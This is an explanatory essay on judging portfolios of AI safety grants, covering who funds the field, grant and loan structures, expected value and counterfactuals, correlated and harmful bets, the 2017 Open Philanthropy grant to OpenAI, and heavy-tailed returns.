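# Evaluating a portfolio of AI safety funding when some bets fail

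## What AI safety funders pay for, and what counts as failure

AI safety funding is the money and computing time that foundations, governments and companies give to people working to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it goes to technical research, especially alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Funders also pay for policy work, training programmes and the running costs of small organisations. Nobody yet knows how to solve the main technical problems, so a funder who backs many attempts should expect a good number to fail. This makes the funder hard to judge, because a run of failed grants can result from either careless giving or good giving on hard problems.

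### Who pays, and how much

Most of the money comes from private philanthropy, and most of that comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. By comparison, it gave a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

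Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Shorter investigations get money to good projects sooner, but they leave less time to find the flaws that will make a project fail.

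The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best overview of the rest of the field. Its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400m | 226 | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60m | – | $350m |
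| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | 89 | $30m |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | 0 | $20m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | 27 | $20m |
| Manifund | Donors on an open platform | $6m | 234 | $6m |
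| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, new to grantmaking | $0 | 0 | $4m |

These rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough because some funders give through others, so the same money can be counted twice. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient, while Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, probably because the bulletin counts all public grants from two funds and Coefficient counts only the kinds of work named above.

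Regranting funds make some of the smallest grants. They give individual experts a budget and let each choose what to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. The largest grant in its 2025 cycle was $200,000 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and the smallest were $50. Calls for proposals on a single theme tend to offer mid-sized grants. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

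### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, runs the most visible government scheme. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million goes to those 60 projects, the average grant is £450,000.

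Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which the AI Security Institute judged on five criteria, including feasibility and "actionability", meaning a clear output and a way that somebody might come to use it. Shortlisted applicants then spent a few weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that judged the final version. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this rule was meant to guard against advocacy bias.

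The winners' methods have little in common. A team at Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives to AI control, and two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project* describes four smaller awards of $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

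There has been no second round. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised one for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected other academic grants to follow. It gave no reason. Several members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the project, have meanwhile co-founded Resolution. The institute recommended that first-round projects last 6 to 24 months, so many will still be running in 2027, and the figures so far show little beyond who received the money.

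### Grants, loans and computing time

A funder does not get a grant back once the recipient has spent it, so the funder's control lies in how and when it pays. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, based on reports on milestones (dated, checkable results on which further funding depends). If a team cannot finish, the AI Security Institute holds a formal review and may end the funding or ask for part of the money back. Large private grants can also be partly conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that still depends on hiring success and computing needs.

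A loan may be repaid, which lets the funder use the money again for somebody else. If a funder lends a laboratory £100,000 without interest and thinks there is a 70% chance of full repayment and a 30% chance of getting nothing, the expected loss is £30,000, plus whatever the funder could have done with the money in the meantime. But a borrower needs future income to repay the loan, and a team that proves theorems about neural networks may never have anything to sell. With an equity investment, the funder instead buys a share of a company, which owes the funder nothing if it fails. The Alignment Project typically gives grants to universities and nonprofits and offers companies investment in return for a stake.

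A compute subsidy gives a project processor time, or credits that buy it. Experiments on modern AI systems need many specialised chips, which academic budgets rarely cover. The Alignment Project offers computing time from Amazon's cloud business, among others. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models. Credits cannot pay a salary, and a team with no engineer to run the experiments may leave them unused. Some funders therefore offer each kind of help separately. Applicants to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* can ask for money, office space or computing time, in any combination.

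### Expected value, the counterfactual and the portfolio

Arguments about AI safety spending often use a term from economics, *expected value*. A project's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, judged before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a £100,000 grant with a 10% chance of a result worth £2 million and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected value of 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000. That is twice its cost, although the grant will probably fail. The weak point of any such calculation is putting a value in pounds on a safety result.

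The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the funder's money. If a funder pays for a dataset that a university would otherwise have paid for six months later, the funder's only effect is to make the dataset available six months earlier. The AI Security Institute applies this test in its Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000. Its *Grants* asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

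The test is hard to apply. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project on the understanding that the money would not influence the selection and would only let the fund support more of the projects already vetted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If so, OpenAI paid for the projects that the panel would have dropped from a smaller budget. These may be weaker than the average of the 60, in which case the average would overstate what the donation achieved. The test is also hard to apply when several funders support the same grantee. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research organisation. If one of them had stayed away, the others might have filled the gap or the organisation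 might have done less, but nobody observed either outcome.

A *portfolio* is all the grants, loans and subsidies that a funder makes under one budget and purpose, including those that fail. Ten grants like the one above cost £1 million and have an expected value of £2 million, and the most likely result is a single success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. With 60 such grants, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.2%. So a sound small portfolio can easily produce no successes, but the same result from a large one is reason to doubt the 10% estimate. Funders who deliberately accept these odds because they expect a few successes to justify the cost of the rest call their approach hits-based giving.

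### Three things called failure

People use the word "failure" for at least three different events, and a funder who counts them together learns little.

The easiest kind of failure to see is when the team never builds the tool or finishes the experiment. Grant staff routinely check for this. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they compare each final report with the outcomes that the institute and the team agreed on. A project that reaches an unwelcome answer has not failed in this way. Resolution, for example, plans to use its grant either to make progress on alignment or to find the obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and finding a convincing obstacle would be very useful. But with so wide an aim, almost any result can pass as a success unless somebody writes down beforehand what a convincing obstacle would look like.

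A project can also fail by delivering everything it promised without changing anything, as when a paper is published but no developer trains or tests a model differently because of it. Resolution made roughly this criticism of its own field in its launch announcement, writing that several nonprofits work on the theory of alignment but none has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. As a new organisation, Resolution has an interest in finding that its predecessors fell short, and their work may still have an effect, since theory can take many years to reach practice. Even so, much of that work would have passed a check on deliverables. A project also changes nothing if someone else's money would have produced the same result at the same time.

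The worst case is a project that does harm. Research on defending computer systems can do this, because the skills needed to find and repair weaknesses also help attackers exploit them. Thinking Machines makes this point in its call for proposals and asks researchers whether they can strengthen a model's defensive skills with little gain to attackers. Harm can also be undramatic. Resolution concedes that by recruiting experienced researchers, who are already scarce, it may worsen the shortage for others who want to found organisations. A project could meet all its goals and still cause such a loss, which would not appear in its final report because it falls outside the project.

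### Was the bet sound, and did the funder stop in time?

Whether the funder made a mistake depends on whether the bet was sound when the funder made it and whether the funder ended it in time, so knowing which of these things happened is not enough to tell. A hypothetical grant shows how the answers to these two questions can differ while the outcome stays the same.

A funder offers a team £300,000 over 18 months, in three instalments of £100,000, to build a detector that recognises when a large language model is lying. The funder values a working detector at £3 million and puts the chance of success at 20%, so the grant's expected value is £600,000, twice its cost. The grant is a good bet on these figures, but the team never gets the detector to work.

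In one version, the funder has read the earlier research and asked two specialists. The method has worked on small models, but nobody has tried it on large ones. After six months the team tries it on large models and finds no signal, and the funder stops with £100,000 spent. This is an *unlucky failure*. The bet was sound given what was known when the funder made it, so the funder should make the same grant again if faced with the same evidence.

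Now suppose that the detector needs access to the internals of a company's model, and that the company had already refused this access to two other groups. The funder could have learned this by sending one email but didn't, so the 20% estimate was never reasonable. This is an *avoidable failure*, meaning one that the funder could have foreseen or prevented with information available at reasonable cost when it decided. But if the only way to learn of the obstacle had been a £200,000 investigation, going ahead without one could have been sensible.

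The last version begins like the unlucky one, with careful checks and then a bad result after six months, which cuts the chance of success from 20% to 1%. The two remaining instalments total £200,000, and the expected benefit of paying them is 1% of £3 million, or £30,000. The funder pays anyway, because it likes the team and has already put in £100,000. That first £100,000 was lost to bad luck, but the £200,000 is a *persistent loss*, money spent on a project after its prospects no longer justified the remaining cost.

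A public list of grants would describe all three in much the same way, as money paid for a detector that does not work, though it would show that the last one cost more. To tell whether any of them was a mistake, an evaluator needs a record of what the funder knew, or could easily have learned, when it signed the grant and again at month six.

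## The argument for judging the whole portfolio

Critics of a funder usually point to one grant that went badly, and few of them have seen the records that would show whether making it was a mistake. Some economists and philanthropists think a funder should be judged by whether the combined results of everything it paid for were worth the money, rather than by any single grant.

### Where the argument comes from

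One version of the argument comes from the study of industrial policy, which is government action to change what an economy produces, such as subsidising solar panels or semiconductors. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, argue that governments do not need to pick winners so long as they can "let losers go". They are answering economists who commonly object that governments cannot pick winners, because officials know too little about which ventures deserve help and firms lobby for money they should not get. Nobody knows beforehand which ventures will work, so a government that never backs a failure has been too timid. One of their examples is Fundación Chile, which supported many new ventures in Chile. Four of them, above all salmon farming, reportedly paid for all the others.

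Rodrik (2024) turns this into a test in his lecture slides *Remaking Industrial Policy*. He asks how the overall portfolio performs, and counts a failed venture against the government only if officials could have avoided it with what they knew at the time or let it go on too long. These two faults are the avoidable failure and the persistent loss from the lie-detector example. His own example is Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that failed despite American government backing, while a similar loan helped Tesla survive. Soon after Solyndra's collapse, the Washington think tank ITIF argued along the same lines in *Energy Innovation If You Don't Occasionally Fail You're Doing It Wrong* (2011). It said the real difficulty was telling good bets that might fail from bad bets that officials should never have made.

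The philanthropic version of the argument dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published an essay on "hits-based giving". It was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. At equal cost, it rated a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths as highly as preventing 500 for certain. It added that foundations are well placed to make riskier bets because they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience.

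Juhász and her co-authors rely on the government's ability to get out of a bad venture, while Open Philanthropy relied mostly on choosing good ones, by finding well-informed staff and trusting their judgement. Both versions of the argument depend on roughly the same assumptions: nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects will succeed, a success is worth far more than the funder stakes on it, the projects do not all fail for the same reason, a failed project does no damage beyond the money lost, and the funder stops paying once a project has clearly failed.

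For example, a funder might make twenty grants of $0.5 million, each with a 10% chance of producing something worth $10 million and otherwise producing nothing. Together the grants cost $10 million and have an expected value of 20 × 0.1 × $10 million = $20 million. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

### How well must a funder choose?

The argument for judging the whole portfolio depends on funders having enough skill to raise the odds of picking a success, but not enough to make those odds high. If they could predict success perfectly, every failure would be a mistake. With no ability to tell promising projects from hopeless ones, they would do just as well choosing at random. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, warned within months of Open Philanthropy's essay that hits-based giving becomes random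 giving when selection is poor. He offered $1,500 to get somebody to count the hits.

The current version of Coefficient Giving's essay *Hits-Based Giving* describes hits as rare and hard to predict, but it also reports that past performance predicts future results and lists this among the funder's most consistent findings. It gives no figures for this, so an outsider can't tell how much the funder's selection adds.

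In the twenty-grant example, each grant needs only a 5% chance of success for the funder to break even on average, since 0.05 × $10 million equals the $0.5 million cost. But one round of results is weak evidence of whether the funder has reached that level. All twenty grants fail 36% of the time if the true chance is 5%, and 12% of the time if it is 10%. A round with no successes is therefore only about three times as likely from a funder that breaks even on average as from one that doubles its money. Telling the two apart takes many more grants, or evidence other than the number of successes.

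### Is a success worth that much?

The historical cases are impressive, but donors remember them because they worked. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the contraceptive pill when few others would. Open Philanthropy admitted in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible and asked how many projects had failed for each success. It answered that these donors would have appeared on a fairly short list of the leading philanthropists in their fields, so it had not picked them out of a huge crowd. That is a fair point, but nobody can work out the return without knowing the number of failures.

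Unlike salmon farming, safety research mostly earns no income that can be compared with the cost of failed ventures, so the $10 million in the example would have to be somebody's estimate. Government lenders have a milder form of this problem. Resources' *Loan Guarantees Reconsidered* points out that it is difficult to identify learning spillovers, the lessons that other firms take from a subsidised project without paying for them.

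Such estimates are likely to be too high. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and it treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper. Selection makes the problem worse, because funders pick the proposals that look best, and some look best only because somebody overestimated them. If a success in the example is worth $4 million instead of $10 million, the twenty grants return $8 million on $10 million spent, even if the hit rate is exactly as forecast. The hits that Coefficient Giving showcases are in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare. They make it believable that a foundation can find large successes, but they are weak evidence about how large a success in AI safety would be.

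### When the bets fail together

The 12% figure depends on the grants succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that all twenty rest on one assumption, for example that methods which work on today's AI models will also work on much more capable ones. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed.

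Each grant still has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of success, so the expected value is still $20 million. The chance that all twenty fail is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^20, which is 51%.

| Result of the twenty grants | Independent grants | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $20m | $20m |
| No success | 12% | 51% |
| One success, which just covers the cost | 27% | 3% |
| Two or three successes | 48% | 17% |
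| Four or more successes | 13% | 29% |

Making more grants does not help much if they all depend on the same assumption. The chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.003% with 100 independent grants, but it can never fall below 50% if the grants share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Spreading the grants over different assumptions helps more. If ten grants rest on one such assumption and ten on another, unrelated one, the chance that all twenty fail drops to 31%, at the same cost and expected value.

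Linked grants may be worse even for a funder that cares only about expected value, because successes in safety research may not each add their full $10 million. If the aim is to have at least one method that works, a second and third success on similar lines may add little, so the chance of getting any success matters most. That chance is 88% for the independent grants and 49% for the linked ones.

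A shared assumption can also be worth testing before the funder spends the money. Without a test, the funder expects a net gain of $10 million. If it could learn for certain whether the assumption was true, it would spend nothing half the time, and the other half it would spend $10 million and expect $40 million back, for an average net gain of $15 million. That information is therefore worth up to $5 million to this funder, or half its budget.

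If all twenty of the linked grants fail, the chance that their shared assumption was true drops from 50% to about 1%. The funder has learned that the assumption was probably false, but it has learned very little about whether its staff choose well, so it would be wrong to count the failures as twenty separate mistakes.

AI safety funding probably has a good deal of this correlation. Most of the money comes from one funder, and hits-based giving, as Open Philanthropy described it in 2016, deliberately keeps the number of decision-makers small because committees tend to weed out unusual ideas. But one mistaken belief, say about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, can then affect every grant a decision-maker makes. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview. This protects it if it is wrong about which causes matter,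 but protects its AI grants less if it is wrong about AI.

### When a grant can do harm

The worst result considered so far is a wasted $0.5 million. Investors' losses are normally limited in the same way, because a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the share. A grant-maker also loses only its money, but it is supposed to care about everyone else, and some AI safety grants could leave the world worse off.

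Open Philanthropy faced this problem in its work on AI governance, the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in the winter of 2020–21, called the problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

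Open Philanthropy's arithmetic shows how much this doubt can reduce a grant's value. In the example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the same grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The cost per unit doubles even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm. If the possible harm were 200 units, the expected value would be zero.

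The twenty grants are even more fragile because their chance of success is lower. If each one has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of damage as well as its 10% chance of a $10 million benefit, the portfolio's expected value drops from $20 million to $10 million, which eliminates the entire expected gain. The chance that at least one grant does damage is 64%. Adding more grants reduces the risk of total failure but increases the risk that at least one does harm.

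When Open Philanthropy could not tell whether a goal would help or harm, it often chose not to prioritise it. It paid instead for research into which goals would help, for training and career support, and for advice to governments. This is a reasonable way to buy information, but some doubt remains, because the effect of training people for AI policy depends on what they later push for. Open Philanthropy wrote that it faced this uncertainty more often in governance grants than in technical alignment grants. Its largest early AI grant was mainly a bet on influence over an AI developer, and people still argue about whether it did more good than harm.

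### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. *OpenAI general support* (2017) justified the grant more by this partnership than by what the money would buy. If AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was likely to be extremely important, and somebody concerned about safety would be on its board. The write-up said Open Philanthropy was generally willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact, an approach called hits-based giving.

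It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have helped Open Philanthropy understand OpenAI better than other funders did, but they also made it harder for anyone involved to turn the grant down.

Criticism of the grant began immediately, years before OpenAI had a famous product. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman wrote that OpenAI was probably not working on problems that mattered much for superintelligence. In his view, it presented ordinary work on AI capabilities as a route to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from groups working directly on safety. Later critics have more often complained that OpenAI was too good at advancing AI and that the grant helped it do so. One of them noted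 that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total spending. By that figure, the grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of OpenAI's budget. These critics add that the grant made OpenAI look safer than it was, and that the board seat achieved little. Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

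Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company before 2019. If he is right, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's commercial turn. Other defenders argue that a seat on the board of a leading AI developer was cheap at $30 million. They point out that when the board dismissed Altman, traders on prediction markets thought he might well stay out, so the board's power was not obviously illusory.

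Moskovitz has an interest in this answer, and it doesn't fully address the complaint. Even if OpenAI was certain to exist without the grant, an extra $30 million could have sped it up, since a research group with more money can run more experiments before it has to impress investors. But OpenAI's later conduct doesn't show that the grant was a bad bet in 2017, or even that it did harm, because OpenAI might have behaved the same way or worse without Karnofsky on the board. Little is public about what he achieved there. The strongest criticism seems to be of the reasoning at the time. The write-up discusses the possible benefits at length and says that general support would probably be good in itself, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the money would speed up dangerous work.

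This makes it awkward to judge Open Philanthropy's AI portfolio as a whole. In principle, one can add up the value of every grant, counting harmful grants as negative. But if OpenAI matters as much as both sides believe, the value of this grant could outweigh that of all the others combined, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is positive or negative.

### Does the funder let its losers go?

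Juhász and her co-authors' case depends mostly on ending support for failing projects, which they admit is hard. Political pressure builds to keep such projects going, and the American government kept backing Solyndra long after its prospects had gone. Juhász and her colleagues recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and explicit ways to reverse course as safeguards.

Critics on the free-market side doubt that officials would use them. A Cato Institute article on Rodrik's proposals draws on public choice economics, which assumes that people in government are as self-interested as everyone else. An official who chose a project has a reason to keep it going until someone else is responsible for it. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on who decides on a programme's next payment and what that person loses by refusing it.

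A foundation doesn't answer to voters, which should make it easier to stop funding a failing project. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy also advised giving strong leaders money with few or no conditions. That suits research, where a good team should be free to drop a plan that isn't working. It fits badly with benchmarks and close monitoring, and it can leave the funder with no natural point to stop until the grant comes up for renewal.

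The savings from stopping early are useful but limited. Suppose the funder in the example pays each grant in two equal installments, and nine of the eighteen expected failures are obvious by the midpoint. The funder saves 9 × $0.25 million = $2.25 million, over a fifth of its budget and enough for four more grants. These savings cannot make up for a hit rate of 2% or for grants that do serious damage.

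### Can the argument excuse anything?

A funder that takes the portfolio view can answer any complaint. It can say that individual failures are to be expected when pursuing large successes, and that if there are no successes yet, they may take decades. Coefficient Giving lists several disappointments of its own. Gene-drive technology against malaria has advanced but has not yet saved lives, Congress and others never authorised most of the pandemic preparedness money that its grantees argued for, and many science projects finished without moving their fields forward. Coefficient Giving may well be right to regard these as part of pursuing large successes, but a funder with poor judgement could defend its failures in the same way.

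In the 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said it expected outsiders to often see its decisions as overconfident and underinformed, and it did not expect to be able to justify them fully in writing. It listed some signs that distinguish a hits-based approach from arrogance, such as admitting uncertainty and working hard to understand the case against one's own ideas. These are good habits, but a funder can have them and still be wrong about which projects are worth funding.

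The best reply is that "judge the portfolio" is a real test only if the funder writes down, before it awards any grants, what will count as a success, when it will check, and what result would make it stop. The funder in the example might decide that a grant succeeds if at least two AI developers use its result within four years, and that it will close the programme if the first forty grants all fail. If its 10% estimate is right and the grants are independent, the chance that all forty fail is only 1.5%, so it would rarely close a good programme by mistake. If the grants share the 50% assumption, all forty will fail about half the time, and the funder would do better to write down what would show the assumption to be false. Resources recommends part of this for energy lending, where it says governments that keep their loan guarantees should evaluate afterwards whether they worked.

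Some funders have moved in this direction. Coefficient Giving now declines to fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, and its staff forecast each grant's odds and track the forecasts. Even for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. In the deeper review, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks", whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one, and whether OpenAI was still among the few leading AI research groups. A grant that sped up dangerous research would have helped OpenAI pass that last check. Nobody had said what a significant positive force would do differently from an insignificant or harmful one, so the reviewers would have had to set the standard after seeing the result.

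## Measuring overall return when a few grants produce most of it

A funder that sets its standard of success in advance still has to decide what to count. Five measures are common, and a portfolio can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measure is the *hit rate*, the share of funded projects that reach the success standard. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) was a fund inside USAID, the American government's former foreign aid agency, that paid for new ways of reducing poverty. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023), by the economist and DIV co-founder Michael Kremer, analyses DIV's early grants and counts an innovation as a hit if it reached more than a million people. It reports that 17% of small pilots and 25% of mid-sized awards were hits, as was the only large award, for water treatment dispensers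 in East Africa. But the pilots reached 8.3 people per dollar, while the large award reached 2.2 million people for $7.4 million, or about 0.3 per dollar.

Hit rates are more useful for learning which kinds of project tend to succeed. Kremer (2024) found that 63% of DIV's innovations backed by an earlier randomised trial reached a million people, against 12% of those without one. The samples are small, probably about five out of eight innovations against four out of 33. Innovators may also run trials only when they already expect to succeed.

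*Cost per output* is the money spent divided by something countable, such as papers published or people reached. It treats all units as equal, so a pair of reading glasses counts for as much as years of clean water. It's also easy to miscalculate. USAID's *DIVidends*, a brochure on DIV's first decade, lists $149 million invested over the ten years and 55 million lives improved, but the 55 million comes from a study of only the grants made between 2010 and 2012. Dividing one by the other to get $2.71 per life would therefore be a mistake.

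*Follow-on funding* is money that other funders add after the first grant. According to Devex, a news outlet on international development, $7.24 million from DIV brought in $25 million from others to expand a teaching programme to 12 African countries, or about $3.50 for each dollar from DIV. This suggests that DIV persuaded other funders or picked something they already liked, but it doesn't show that any child learned more. The $25 million is also a cost to society.

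The *benefit–cost ratio* is the value of a portfolio's benefits divided by its total cost, both in present-day money. It comes closest to measuring what matters when funders judge a portfolio as a whole, but it depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits. A benefit of $100 in 20 years counts as $26 today at a rate of 7% and as $55 at 3%. A high ratio on past grants also doesn't show what the next dollar will achieve, because the best opportunities may already be funded.

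The *social rate of return* is the discount rate at which the benefits to everybody would equal the cost. It favours quick results. A dollar that returns $2 after one year has a rate of 100%, while a dollar that returns $17 after ten years has a rate of 33%. Duflo and Kremer (2023) put DIV's benefit–cost ratio at 17 or more and its rate of return above 143%. Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) gives a similar funder a ratio of 5 and a rate of 199%, so the two measures rank the funders differently. Safety research that pays off after decades would have a low rate of return even if it were extremely valuable.

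### The arithmetic of heavy tails

All these measures are harder to interpret when returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the total. The Pareto distribution is a simple model of such returns. In this model, every project is worth at least some minimum x, and the chance that a project is worth more than some larger amount t is (x/t)^α. The lower the exponent α, the more extreme the biggest successes.

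With a power-law exponent of 1.1 and a minimum project value of x, the median project is worth 2^(1/1.1) × x, or about 1.9x. The mean is 1.1/(1.1 − 1) × x = 11x, and only 11^−1.1 of projects, or about 7%, are worth more than that. The best fraction p of projects produces p^(1 − 1/1.1) of the total value, so the top fifth produces 86% and the top one in a thousand produces 53%.

If x is $100,000 and each grant costs $500,000, 83% of the grants are worth less than they cost. The portfolio is still very good, since the mean grant is worth $1.1 million.

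A funder with a few dozen grants will probably never observe that mean. If it makes 40 grants, the chance that they include even one of the top one-in-a-thousand projects, which account for over half of the expected value, is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. In half of all portfolios of 40, the best grant is worth less than about 40x, and the average grant in those portfolios is worth about 3.5x, less than a third of the true mean. About one portfolio in fifty contains a grant worth more than 1,000x, which by itself raises the portfolio's average above 25x.

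If returns follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, the average return of 40 grants falls below the true mean about nine times in ten. Making more grants helps little, because halving the typical error in the average takes about 2,000 times as many grants. For most quantities, it takes only four times as many observations. A disappointing average is therefore weak evidence of bad grantmaking, and a very high one may owe a lot to luck.

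Counting hits doesn't get around this. The table compares three exponents and counts any project worth more than 10x as a hit.

| Exponent | Mean | Median | Hit rate | Share of value from the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11x | 1.9x | 8% | 86% |
| 1.3 | 4.3x | 1.7x | 5% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 3x | 1.6x | 3% | 58% |

A funder that finds exactly two hits among its 40 grants learns almost nothing about which row describes its portfolio, because the chance of that result is similar in all three (21%, 28% and 23% respectively). Yet the mean in the top row is almost four times the mean in the bottom row, mostly because the hits are bigger. A hit rate misses this difference because it counts a project worth 11x the same as one worth 1,000x.

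The mean of 11x depends on successes so large that perhaps nobody has ever seen one. If no project can be worth more than 10,000x, the mean drops to about 7x. A funder with 40 grants has only a 0.2% chance of making one worth more than 10,000x, so its own results are very unlikely to show which mean is right.

### Does research behave like this?

Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, argue that a few projects probably produce most of the return on research, though their evidence is indirect. Few organisations record what each piece of research earned, so the paper uses cinema revenues instead, on the grounds that films also depend on talent, hard work, money and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million, the second most successful film took $349 million and the hundredth about $23 million. These revenues fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of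 about 1.3, and other years gave values around 1.5. With any exponent below 2 the variance is infinite, so in practice the measured spread keeps growing as more data comes in, and standard statistical methods give unstable answers.

They then simulated a country that spends 1% of its national income on research and gains 1% a year in growth from it on average. In most years the research costs slightly more than it brings in, and a few lucky discoveries produce nearly all the gain. Over ten thousand simulated years, research returned on average a third more than it cost, but the cumulative return still fell for long periods. An evaluator who had data from only one of those periods would have recommended closing the programme.

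Box-office revenue is a weak stand-in for research, and Sornette and Zajdenweber mention contrary evidence. A 1957 study of scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory found that their output followed a log-normal distribution, which is also very unequal but has a finite variance. It can look like a Pareto distribution over a wide range. DIV's record is closer to the subject. Kremer's Nobel lecture, *Experimentation, Innovation, and Economics* (2019), reports that the top nine of 41 innovations accounted for more than 95% of the 56 million people reached, and that the top quarter roughly followed a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. That quarter contains only about ten innovations, ranked by users rather than benefit. It seems safe to conclude that returns are very unequal, but the evidence gives little reason to trust a particular exponent.

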